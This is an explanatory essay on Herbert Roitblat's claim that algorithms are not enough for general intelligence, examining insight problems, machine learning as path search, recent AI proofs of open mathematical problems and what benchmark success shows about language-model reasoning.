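# Herbert Roitblat's argument that algorithms are not enough for general intelligence

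## Roitblat's claim and the kind of problem computers solve well

Herbert L. Roitblat, a cognitive scientist and data scientist, argues that artificial intelligence succeeds at problems that people have already put into a form a computer can use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can handle the full range of problems people do, would also have to find problems and put them into that form itself. In his view, no current method does this, and making the models larger will not help. He made the argument in *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (MIT Press, 2020) and has since extended it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are first trained to predict the next piece of text.

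Roitblat came to AI from psychology. According to the *Lecturer Bios* of NACLE, which provides courses for lawyers, he earned his doctorate in psychology at Berkeley and became a professor at the University of Hawaii. There he studied animal cognition, particularly in dolphins. In *Object recognition through eavesdropping*, Xitco and Roitblat (1996) reported that a bottlenose dolphin could pick out an object that another dolphin had just inspected by echolocation, just by listening in. New College of Florida lists a 2003 *Nature* paper on dolphin echolocation that he wrote with two colleagues.

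Around 2000 Roitblat turned to legal search. In American lawsuits each side must hand over the documents that bear on the case, which can run to millions of pages, and he co-founded two companies, DolphinSearch and OrcaTec, that built software for finding them. In CCBJ's *Exploratory Analysis*, an interview for company lawyers, he described language models that use nearby words to tell a court of law from a basketball court. *Document categorization in legal electronic discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared document-sorting software with human reviewers. Two new human teams and two computer systems re-sorted documents that contract attorneys had already sorted for a Justice Department request. According to a summary of the study by OrcaTec (2010), Roitblat's own company, the computers were at least as consistent as the people. The task is a fair example of what he thinks computers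 do well, because lawyers had already defined the two categories, responsive to the request or not, and the software only had to pick one for each document.

Roitblat published an extract from the book as *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, which lists him as principal data scientist at Mimecast, an email security company. The book has twelve chapters. After human intelligence, it covers symbolic AI, machine learning and neural networks, then the building blocks of intelligence, expertise, and the history of algorithms "from people to computers". The last two chapters are on "the coming robopocalypse?" and general intelligence. The technology site TechTalks reviewed the book and interviewed Roitblat in *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, which VentureBeat republished. He also discussed AI in EDRM's legal-search podcast episode *John, Tom and Dr. J discuss AI with Herb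 Roitblat*.

### What the claim is, and what "algorithm" has to mean

Roitblat uses "representation" to mean the form in which a solver receives a problem, which determines what counts as a state, a move and a solution. He claims that every current AI method works within a representation that people have supplied, and that a general intelligence would also have to create representations. As quoted by TechTalks, he writes in the book that "computers will need the capability to define and structure their own problems". The book's abstract illustrates this with the Greek poet Archilochus's contrast between the fox, which knows many things, and the hedgehog, which knows one big thing. Roitblat writes that AI research has been building hedgehogs, and that stacking them together does not produce a fox.

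Someone could accept all of this and still expect current methods to produce the ability to create representations once the models are big enough. So Roitblat also needs the premise that scaling up current methods will not produce it, and much of the disagreement with him is about that premise.

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, calls computational models "in principle, capable of understanding" and holds that understanding requires neither a biological brain nor consciousness. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer only follows rules for handling symbols, and that meaning requires a brain. Roitblat calls that reasoning arbitrary. He thinks the necessary methods are missing. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, says that general intelligence "may be achievable", but only through inventions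 and discoveries that nobody has yet made and whose timing is very hard to predict. He offers no proof that computation is enough, but treats it as a working assumption, as is common in cognitive science.

The book's title is harder to reconcile with this. In computer science, an algorithm is a finite list of exact steps, and a digital computer does everything by carrying out such steps. If algorithms in that sense were not enough, no program could ever be generally intelligent, a conclusion Roitblat rejects. The publisher's description does not resolve the problem, since it states that the brain uses algorithms but that general intelligence is "more than algorithmic processes".

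Roitblat must mean something narrower by "algorithm" than any step-by-step procedure a computer can run. The best reading is that he means a procedure for working through a problem whose states, moves and goal somebody has already defined. One of his examples in the 2024 essay is the addition that children learn at school, where they line up the columns, add each one and carry what is left over. A child or a machine can follow this procedure without understanding it. Elsewhere he contrasts step-by-step procedures with solving an insight problem, which becomes easy only once the solver finds a different way to represent it. He also criticizes methods that rely on rules of thumb, so he can't just mean procedures that guarantee the right answer. A program that devised new representations would still run step by step on a computer, but it would go beyond algorithms in this narrower sense. On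 this reading, the title describes a gap in today's software that later software might fill.

### Well-structured problems, and chess as the model case

Roitblat takes his account of what computers do well from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. In Roitblat's summary of Simon's 1973 paper, a well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution, a problem space (the starting state, the goal state and all the states between) and a set of moves that lead from one state to another. Solving it means finding a sequence of moves that ends at the goal. Roitblat calls this a path problem, in which the solver is given the representation and has to find a way through it.

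Chess fits this description exactly. The start state is 32 pieces in a fixed arrangement on 64 squares. The rules define the legal moves. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 ways to play the first two moves. The test for a win is checkmate, when a player's king is under attack and no legal move can save it. The possible games form a tree, with the starting position at the root and a branch for every legal move from each position, and any game is one path down it. The whole tree is far too large to search to the end, so a typical program follows the branches part of the way, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also replies well.

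Chess is also convenient because both players see the whole position and no dice are involved. The physical pieces also don't matter, so two computers can play an entire game in symbols, without a board.

Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Programs came to win by searching a tree of possible moves. Roitblat argues that the hard part was deciding to treat chess as a tree, which a human did. He tentatively credits the psychologist Adriaan de Groot or the mathematician Claude Shannon. Winning then took better search algorithms and enough computing power.

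An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of the features that make chess well structured. Roitblat's main example is climate change. People could put less carbon into the air or take out what is already there, and Venice could raise its buildings or put flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon. There is no agreed list of moves, the effects of a move may not show for years, and no test can show that the problem is solved. Much of the work is deciding which problem to work on. Roitblat says that when people apply AI to such a problem, they usually simplify it into a well-structured one first, and the answer to the simplified problem may not answer the original.

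Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and he saw no reason to suppose that ill-structured problems would require unknown techniques. In his view, a program could draw on information from memory and its surroundings as it worked, so that at any given moment it was working on a fairly well-structured problem. Roitblat keeps Simon's definition but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, so his argument must depend on more than the definition.

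### Machine learning as a path through numbers

Roitblat argues that his claim also covers machine learning, even though nobody writes out the moves for a program that learns from examples. Such a program, he says, consists of three sets of numbers. One represents the inputs and another the outputs. The third holds the parameters, the values that turn inputs into outputs, and training changes only these.

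TechTalks gives the example of predicting rain from humidity and temperature, and a toy version shows how the parameters change. Humidity *h* and temperature *t* are each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes a score *s* = *w*₁*h* + *w*₂*t* + *b* and turns it into a probability of rain, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The parameters *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* all start at zero, so the model gives a 50% chance of rain whatever the weather. If it rained on a day with *h* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.3, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 1 (in practice it is usually much smaller), the standard rule multiplies the error by each input and adds the result to that input's weight, then adds the error itself to *b*. The parameters move from (0, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0.15, 0.5), and the model now gives about a 70% chance of rain for the same day. The next example changes the parameters again. Adjusting a model's numbers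 in small steps, each of which reduces a measured error, is called gradient descent.

The toy example therefore has all the parts of a path problem. The start state is the first set of parameter values, the moves are the adjustments, and the test is whether the error has become small enough. A large language model differs in having billions of parameters instead of three. Training even has an advantage over chess, because the error measures how well the model is doing at every step. Most machine learning depends on a measure like this of the distance to the goal, as Roitblat points out in the extract from his book.

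The toy also shows the limit he has in mind. Whoever wrote it decided that rain was the question, that humidity and temperature were the things to look at, and how to count errors. If air pressure matters more than either, no setting of the three parameters will bring it in. Roitblat borrows a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, learning = representation + evaluation + optimization, and credits people with the representation and the evaluation. That leaves the machine with the optimization. (His name for everything that people supply is "anthropogenic debt".)

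His book goes through the branches of AI in the same way, according to TechTalks. In symbolic AI, developers write out the rules and facts by hand. This works for chess and calculus but fails at much of what a one-year-old or a rat can do. Supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, is more flexible because the model can handle cases it has not seen, "at least those within a certain range". But the designer still chooses the representation, which Roitblat thinks may be the most crucial part of the design. In deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple units, the designer also chooses the number and type of layers and which error to reduce. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There are usually far too many combinations of actions to try them all, so people have to simplify the problem. For example, OpenAI Five, which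 mastered the video game Dota 2, played a version with fewer characters to choose from.

TechTalks also asked Roitblat about newer directions, including self-supervised learning, in which a model gets its targets from the data itself, as language models do when they predict text. He said that these ideas would make "more powerful problem solvers (for path problems)" but that none of them explained where the space of possible solutions comes from. That is true of all of them, but to different degrees. The designers of the Dota program shaped the particular game it had to learn, whereas the designers of a language model train it to predict the next piece of text, which may be about anything.

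### Do deep networks learn their own representations?

Researchers often say that deep learning networks form their own representations, and that this is the point of deep learning. Roitblat says in the book that "this is incorrect", because people choose the network's structure, and the structure determines what representations it can derive from its inputs.

The reply is that nobody writes the features inside a trained network by hand. In a network that has learned to sort photographs, units in the early layers typically respond to edges, and units in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects. Training produced these detectors because they reduced the error. Roitblat's reason shows only that a network's structure limits what it can represent, which leaves open what it will represent after training. That limit can also be very loose. With enough units, even a network with a single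 hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of its inputs over a bounded range.

Roitblat's later article *State of thought on GenAI* (2024) lists embeddings, the strings of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, among the things that human designers provide. Designers do choose to use embeddings and decide how long they should be, but the numbers come from training, as the same article explains. It reports that in one well-known set of embeddings "hot" is closer to "cool" (a similarity of 0.52) than to "warm" (0.43). Nobody chose those values, so the representation is learned. But it is also a poor guide to what "hot" means, which is the point Roitblat wanted to make.

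He has a better precedent in an older dispute, which is also the source of the word "TRICS" in the title of his ninth chapter, "Intelligent hacks and TRICS". In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a simple network that learned to form English past tenses. Lachter and Bever objected that the network received its words in a code based on speech sounds, which already contained most of the difficult part of the problem. They called such devices TRICS, for "The Representation It Crucially Supposes". Roitblat suspects that language models may owe some of their success to similar help that nobody has noticed. Michael Carroll, commenting under the article, answered that the sound code was a reasonable choice, since children presumably learn words as sounds too, and may well know the sounds before the grammar.

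Carroll's point applies well beyond past tenses. People do not start from nothing, since they have eyes, ears and a brain whose general layout they did not choose. If any supplied structure disqualifies a solver, it also disqualifies people. Roitblat is right that designers set the outer representation, meaning the inputs, the outputs and the measure of error, but his flat denial is wrong about the features that form inside it. The question for general intelligence is whether a solver can reframe a problem using only what it builds within a format that others chose. The rain model plainly cannot, but the answer is much less clear for a language model, because its format is text, and people often write down new ways of framing problems in text. Roitblat counts the choice of tokens, the pieces of text that such a model works with, as a human contribution, and does not say how loose a format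 would have to be before the solver deserved credit for what it did within it.

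## Insight problems and whether machines can solve them

Roitblat's main example of what current methods cannot do is the insight problem. According to the extract from his book, an insight problem, unlike a path problem, doesn't give the solver a starting state, a goal state or a set of moves. Its wording usually suggests the wrong representation. The solver often can't tell whether it is making progress until it has nearly finished, but once it finds a better representation, the rest may go very quickly.

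### The checkerboard and the socks

Roitblat's most fully worked example is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 32 red squares and 32 black ones, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it easily. Removing two opposite corners, both red, leaves 62 squares, which have the same total area as 31 dominoes. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining squares.

A person could never finish the obvious approach, which is to try every possible layout on the cut board. The full board can be covered in over 12 million ways, and a failed layout doesn't seem to help with the next. A computer might be able to try them all, but its answer would hold only for a board of that size.

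The alternative is to think about colors. Neighboring squares differ in color, so a domino always covers one red and one black square. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each. The cut board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no layout can work. The same argument applies to a board with a thousand squares on each side.

Roitblat says that this "coloring argument" could settle immediately whether dominoes can cover a larger board. This slightly overstates the argument, which can only show that a covering is impossible. Suppose someone cuts out the two black squares next to a red corner and two red squares somewhere else. The board then has 30 squares of each color, but the corner square has no neighbor left, so no domino can cover it.

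His socks problem is simpler. A drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and the question is how many you must take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many educated people try to work out a probability from the ratio, but the ratio is irrelevant because, with only two colors, any three socks include two that match.

A program could solve the sock problem without insight by listing the outcomes. One of the three possible combinations of two socks has no pair, but all four combinations of three socks have one. The ratio misleads people because they expect it to matter in a question like this. Whether a problem takes insight therefore depends partly on who is solving it.

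Psychologists have no accepted definition of an insight problem either, according to the cognitive scientists Batchelder and Alexander (2012) in *Insight Problem Solving*. They instead list eight typical features, one of which is that the way a solver is likely to represent the problem at first is inadequate. They call path problems "move problems" and count the mutilated checkerboard as one because it has a start, a goal and legal moves. So Roitblat's best example of an insight problem is also, on a strict definition, a path problem. Batchelder and Alexander add that a move problem may still require insight into which moves are worth making.

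### The argument in premises

Roitblat's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A general intelligence must be able to solve insight problems, because people can.
2. Nobody can reach an insight by successive approximation, because there is no measure of progress to follow.
3. Current AI works by successive approximation.
4. So current AI cannot solve insight problems, and is not generally intelligent.

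The first premise is reasonable as long as it doesn't require a machine to solve insight problems reliably, since people often fail at them too. For over 25 years Batchelder gave students a puzzle about a ten-volume encyclopedia standing in order on a shelf, with 100 pages in each volume. They had to work out how many sheets of paper a bookworm eats through from the first page of volume one to the last page of volume ten. The common answer is 500, but the right answer is 402, because the first page of volume one is on the side next to volume two. The worm eats through eight whole volumes of 50 sheets each, plus one sheet each from volumes one and ten. Of more than 2,000 students, only one solved it in the ten minutes allowed.

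The third premise has a bigger problem, because "works by" can refer either to how a system is trained or to how it solves a particular problem. Language models are trained by gradient descent, which is successive approximation. In the standard setup, though, the parameters stay fixed when the trained model works on a new puzzle. The model writes out an attempt, and may abandon it and write another, without any numerical measure of how far it is from the answer. The third premise is therefore true mainly of training, while the second is about how a solver works on one problem. Evolution also proceeds by small steps, each kept because it helped, and it produced people, who have insights. To connect the two premises, Roitblat has to show that gradient descent cannot produce a solver that changes its own representations.

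Roitblat quotes a metaphor from Simon and the psychologist Craig Kaplan, in which someone looking for a diamond in a huge dark room can grope around for it or look for the light switch. He says current models can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless their designers built in both.

### Insight as a kind of search

Kaplan and Simon drew a different lesson from their metaphor, since looking for a light switch is also a search. *In Search of Insight* (1990) argues that people solve insight problems by searching among representations, much as they search among moves, guided by features of the problem and simple rules of thumb.

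They tested this with the mutilated checkerboard, giving participants one of four boards. The squares were blank on one, colored as usual on another, labeled "black" and "pink" on a third, and labeled "bread" and "butter" on the fourth. People with the bread-and-butter board tended to solve the problem fastest, and people with the blank board were slowest. People expect a checkerboard to have two colors, so the colors are easy to ignore. The words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected on a checkerboard, and they also suggest a pair.

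Kaplan and Simon also found that successful solvers looked for what stayed the same across their failed attempts. On the cut board, 30 dominoes cover 30 red squares and 30 black ones, so the two squares left over are always black. Someone who notices this after a few attempts has almost found the coloring argument. Roitblat writes that "until the right structure is achieved, all solutions are wrong", which is true, but wrong solutions can still help a solver find the right structure. A program can also look for regularities in failed attempts.

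Later psychologists explained some insights by ordinary search. In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle published a theory of how people solve puzzles such as joining nine dots in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. They proposed that people pick the line that crosses off the most dots, then compare the dots remaining with the lines remaining. When too many dots seem to remain, people start considering other kinds of line, including ones that run outside the square. In this theory, measuring progress leads people to the new representation. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, a study with 168 participants, similarly treats insight as an interplay between search and changes of representation.

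People can also change a representation methodically, without a sudden insight. Hélie and Pizlo, in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence*, discuss the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 10¹⁷ possible tours, yet people draw a nearly optimal one in about a minute. They seem to group the cities into clusters, order the clusters, and then order the cities within each one. This replaces the original problem with an easier one.

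Some evidence also supports Roitblat. The psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution as they worked. According to Batchelder and Alexander, the ratings predicted when people would announce an answer, but the answers were often wrong, which fits the idea that solvers lack a reliable sense of progress. Batchelder and Alexander also doubt that the theories built around particular puzzles will generalize, and in 2012 they found no formal theory that made precise predictions across a wide range of insight problems.

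### "No algorithm can" and "no general method is known"

Roitblat states his second premise more strongly in the 2025 essay than in the book extract. In the extract, he says that insight problems generally can't be solved by a step-by-step procedure, "or if they can, the process is extremely tedious". In the essay, he says that they can't be solved that way, though he allows that brute force may work on specific instances.

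The stronger version is false for mathematical puzzles. A program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually reach the coloring argument. This step-by-step procedure works for any statement that has a proof, but it would be far too slow to be practical. The serious question is whether a machine can find a good representation in a reasonable time.

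Roitblat cites *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) only as a reference for the puzzle, but its results bear on whether machines can solve it. In it, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere turned the checkerboard into a logical formula that is true only if the dominoes fit. The running time of standard programs for such formulas grows exponentially with the size of the board. The researchers agreed that the coloring argument rests on an abstraction that automated reasoning has trouble discovering, but they found another short argument that is much easier for a computer. It relies on the fact that dominoes can often be rearranged without changing which squares they cover. For example, two dominoes that fill a two-by-two block can lie horizontally or vertically, so a search can ignore one option without missing a solution. They used steps of this kind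 to build short proofs, which a verified proof checker accepted.

This result gives Roitblat some support, since people designed the logical system and worked out the argument. It also shows that trying every layout and seeing the point about colors are not the only ways to solve the problem. A third method takes little insight to apply and works on large boards.

The weaker claim that nobody knows a general method for finding good representations still stands. This is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write the method down, but it matters less for a model that learns from examples, because training regularly produces abilities nobody knows how to program by hand. Whether training has produced the ability to find good representations is an empirical question.

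### Problems with no known answer

In February 2025, Roitblat wrote that models can report insight solutions that people have already found and described on the web, but predicted that they would not be able to solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer".

Models have since solved many problems with no known answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had put to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a solver might find by trying many cases. Most of the results prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

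However, not every open problem is an insight problem, and some of these successes may owe more to stamina than to insight. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used tools that were already known. In the same article, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AIs can keep going for longer than mathematicians, and in worse territory, without getting overwhelmed. Roitblat could fairly call that fast, blind search rather than insight.

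This is harder to say of the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can focus near the center and become far more intense there. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured how much milder this focusing is if you average over a period of time instead of taking the worst moment. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions and had partial results in higher ones. One of their main methods was to split the wave into pieces traveling in slightly different directions and work from one scale to the next.

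OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. As Wang (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, it adds two new variables for each coordinate of space and time, then constructs a conserved quantity in this larger space. One part of that quantity, the density *μ*, is the square of a filtered version of the wave. Because the pieces of the wave are added together before squaring, *μ* keeps track of how they reinforce and cancel each other. The older method passes that information through a chain of inequalities, and Wang suggests that some of it may get lost at each one.

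The proof then uses *μ* to set up a Monge–Ampère equation, which fixes the determinant of a function's second derivatives. In *n* dimensions this determinant has *n* factors. A fixed background supplies one, and the other *n* − 1 give the solution a depth of roughly *μ*^(1/(*n*−1)). Multiplying the depth by the density gives *μ*^(*n*/(*n*−1)). Since *μ* is the square of the wave's size, this is the size raised to the power 2*n*/(*n*−1), the critical exponent in Sogge's conjecture. The remaining steps show that the total of this quantity at later times can't greatly exceed its value at the start.

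This looks very much like a new representation, because it turns a question about overlapping pieces of a wave into one about a conserved quantity in a space that is not part of the original problem. But a lot of hard work follows, so it does not fit the idea of a sudden insight that makes everything easy.

The second case is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 it had reached about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, starting from facts about multiplying polynomials. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, then showed that the ingredients of that proof cannot give a lower exponent. Any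 improvement would need a different method, and whether one exists remained open.

In November the model proved, with a very different argument, that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm did beat 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether the entries in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The central step turns a problem about counting multiplications into one about distances, by assigning each array of numbers a value that behaves like a distance. Matrix multiplication becomes a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4. The model also proved the separate theorem. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s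 Maths Problem* that nobody had asked for it, and that OpenAI didn't notice the theorem answered a question open since the 1970s.

A defender of Roitblat might object that these proofs rely on existing mathematics. Wang traces the approach to local smoothing back to work by Denis Serre, who had combined a conserved quantity with a simpler Monge–Ampère equation. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, finds several reused tools in the 9/4 upper bound, as well as new ones. But human insight also draws on existing knowledge. One of Batchelder and Alexander's eight features is that the solution uses knowledge the solver already has, as Archimedes already knew that baths overflow. Hélie and Pizlo note that people often reach a new representation through an analogy.

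The prediction of February 2025 was therefore wrong, unless Roitblat can show that these were not insight problems. He could argue this from his own definitions. There is a definite test for whether a proof is correct, and the proof-checking language Lean can apply it automatically. The axioms are the start, the rules of inference are the moves, and the theorem is the goal. On this view, finding a proof is a path problem, however hard it is.

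This reply would also rule out his own examples. The checkerboard, the socks and the Königsberg bridges (whether someone can walk through the city crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once) are all mathematical puzzles with definite answers. If a definite test turns a problem into a path problem, none of them is an insight problem. He could say instead that a path problem needs both a test for the finished answer and a measure of progress along the way. The checkerboard would then still count as an insight problem. But Lean only checks whether each step is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion, so the local smoothing conjecture would count as an insight problem too.

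Roitblat would do better to rest his case on problems like climate change instead of mathematics, because people disagree about what would count as a solution to them. Proofs are little evidence about whether machines can solve such problems. But this would be a different argument from the one about insight, because these problems are hard for lack of an agreed goal, and a clever change of representation may not supply one.

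## What a language model's success on tests can show

Roitblat also argues that a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, whatever kind of problem the model solved. Between 2023 and 2025 he used this point to argue that language models paraphrase their training text and do not reason.

### One task or many

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already primitive examples of general intelligence, mainly because they could do a wide variety of tasks without specific training on each. Roitblat, in *Language Models Not Artificial General Intelligence*, replies that these are all the same task, predicting the next word from the words before it. Translating a letter and answering a chemistry question look different to the user, but in both cases the model is continuing a text. He says this is all the model needs to do if its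 training text contained the problem or a similar one.

Roitblat is right about the form of a language model's output, but the form shows little about what producing that output requires. By the same reasoning, a student typing an exam would have only one task, choosing the next key. A model that reliably predicts what follows "36 + 59 =" has to get the sum right somehow. Developers now also train models with rewards for correct answers, so predicting text is no longer their only training.

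Roitblat, in *Claims That Large Language Models Achieve Higher Cognitive Functions Are Bogus*, asks where a model's reasoning could come from, since nobody built it in. Some researchers say that it emerges as models grow, which he compares to saying "then a miracle occurs". But ordinary training could produce it. Training keeps changes that reduce the error, and when there are too many possible problems to memorize, a working procedure reduces the error more than stored answers do. For example, a large model might store the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but no model could store the sums of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. This doesn't prove that training finds a procedure for adding them.

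### What a passed test leaves open

Roitblat thinks people commit a logical fallacy when they conclude that a model reasons because it passes a test that a reasoning model would pass. The fallacy is called affirming the consequent, and it has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A". In *State of thought on GenAI*, he illustrates it with the absurd argument that robots from outer space must have killed Abraham Lincoln, because Lincoln would be dead if they had, and he is dead.

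In his essay on machine understanding, Roitblat compares two people who passed the bar exam with identical answers. One studied law, and the other memorized the answers without learning any law.

Roitblat also relies on the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that holding a sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk like a person without doing any thinking of its own. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior, as well as on the behavior itself.

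Block's argument requires only that this machine be possible in principle. If a conversation has 100 turns and ten sensible replies at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The argument shows that good conversation could come from something other than intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that an actual machine works by looking up whole conversations.

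Roitblat applies the point to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers. WinoGrande, from 2019, is meant to test common sense with questions about what an ambiguous word refers to. In an example from the older test it is based on, a city council refuses some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the council, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Roitblat suggests that a model might get both right without common sense, because "feared" may appear more often near words for councils. He adds that ten models had scored above 85% using different methods, so a model's method can't be inferred from its score.

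WinoGrande's designers used an algorithm to remove questions that could be answered from word associations. This makes Roitblat's explanation less likely, although the algorithm could remove only questions whose associations it detected.

Roitblat is less convincing on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Roitblat proposes that a company could generate every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints and pay people to label the rules. The model would then only reproduce what the labelers had decided.

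He calls this scenario plausible, but there are too many possible grids for it to work. A grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors for each square, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ grids of that size. Even three-by-three grids come in a billion versions, and a person labeling one every second would need over 30 years. A company could more realistically train a model on a large sample of similar puzzles. The model might then learn a skill that works only on puzzles of this kind, which is enough for Roitblat's argument.

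Roitblat gives a real example of how this can happen. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two groups of six drawings and must say what all the drawings in one group share that those in the other lack. The answer can be any visual idea. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, then had it choose which of two images belonged with a group. The network did passably, but Kharagorgiev had turned an open question into a choice between two options.

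### Comparing explanations

The fallacy is treating B as proof of A. Scientists routinely infer causes from effects without making this mistake, by asking which possible cause makes the effect most likely. Physicists inferred the existence of electrons this way, and Roitblat himself points out that nobody has ever seen one.

Probability theory gives a rule for such comparisons. Suppose that a model either reasons or has memorized answers:

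odds of reasoning after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it reasons) / P(pass if it has memorized)

If the test questions are widely available on the web, a model that reasons and a model that memorizes might both pass 90% of the time. The ratio of their pass rates is then 1, so a pass is no evidence either way, as Roitblat says. If the questions are new, and the reasoning model would still pass 90% of the time but the memorizing model only 10%, the ratio is 9, and a pass multiplies the odds that the model reasons by nine.

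Roitblat holds that saying that a language model reasons is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which amounts to giving the claim low starting odds. But even if the odds start at 1 to 100, passing three independent tests of this kind would raise them to 729 to 100, or about 7 to 1. The tests must be independent because the same shortcut might work on three tests with the same format.

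Roitblat compares explanations too. He appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and concludes that the models are paraphrasing. This is legitimate, but it means he can't also dismiss test results for having more than one possible explanation. Occam's razor also applies only when the explanations fit the evidence about equally well.

If language models succeed by memorization, they should do worse on new problems, and Roitblat cites evidence that ChatGPT did. It performed 48% better on LeetCode programming problems that had appeared before its training than on later ones. This supports him, but if the figure is a ratio, ChatGPT's success rate on the later problems was still about two-thirds of its rate on the earlier ones. The proofs of open mathematical problems are much harder to explain by memorization, because there were no answers to memorize.

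### Roitblat's theory of understanding

In the 2024 essay, Roitblat explains what would be enough if a passed test isn't. He uses a distinction that the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew in 1948 between intervening variables, which only summarize observations, and hypothetical constructs, which are things that scientists think exist but have not observed, and that would explain the observations.

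Roitblat's example of an intervening variable is electrical resistance, defined as voltage divided by current. If 10 volts push 2 amps through a wire, its resistance is 5 ohms. The resistance can't explain why the current is 2 amps, because the 5 ohms came from dividing by that current. Electrons, his example of a hypothetical construct, do explain it, because they move through the wire and collide with its atoms.

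Roitblat says that when AI researchers talk about reasoning, they confuse a model's high score on reasoning tests with the process that produced it. If "reasoning" just means a high score, it can't explain the score. To explain it, reasoning would have to be a process inside the model.

Roitblat makes a similar argument about meaning. Language models are built on the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. He imagines a model trained only on two sentences about a team that struggles through three quarters of a game. The sentences are identical except that one ends with "won" and the other with "lost". Judged by context alone, the two words would mean nearly the same thing. He adds that if meaning were only context, anything that fit the statistics of language would be correct. People can tell when a fluent sentence is false, so they must know more than those statistics.

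Roitblat thinks language models lack concepts, which he believes are like small, informal theories. A child who gets cotton candy at the zoo forms a theory that predicts cotton candy on every later visit. Someone who knows what an apple is can expect a real apple to taste good and a wax one not to, even though they look alike. In his view, understanding a sentence means connecting it to such concepts, which must be separate from the statistics of language. He lists likely features of concepts, such as representing causes, but warns against turning the list into another test, because a model might pass that without understanding too.

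The won-and-lost example depends on having only two sentences. A larger body of text would describe winners celebrating and collecting trophies and losers getting knocked out, so "won" and "lost" would appear in different contexts. Roitblat allows that more text offers more relations to learn, but says they are still only relations between words. However, a system trained on words need not learn only relations between words. A physicist with only meter readings can use them as evidence for electrons, and a model might likewise form a concept because it helps to predict the text. Whether models do this depends on how they work internally.

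### Feathers and lead

Roitblat thinks a model's mistakes reveal more about how it works than its successes do. In the 2024 essay, he reports asking ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. It answered that they weigh the same, even though it correctly stated in that reply that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

Roitblat then searched Google for different versions of the question. The familiar riddle, which compares a pound of lead with a pound of feathers, had 4,750 results with lead first and 1,240 with feathers first. A version with a kilogram of each had seven. His own version had one, which someone had posted after ChatGPT's training. He concludes that the answer came from the question's similarity to the familiar riddle rather than from the meaning of the words.

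This is a plausible explanation of the mistake, though search results are only a rough guide to what was in the training text. It also infers a cause from an effect, which is reasonable here for the same reason it can be reasonable with successes. But the mistake doesn't show that the model had no concept of weight, because a familiar pattern can mislead someone who has the right concept. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah.

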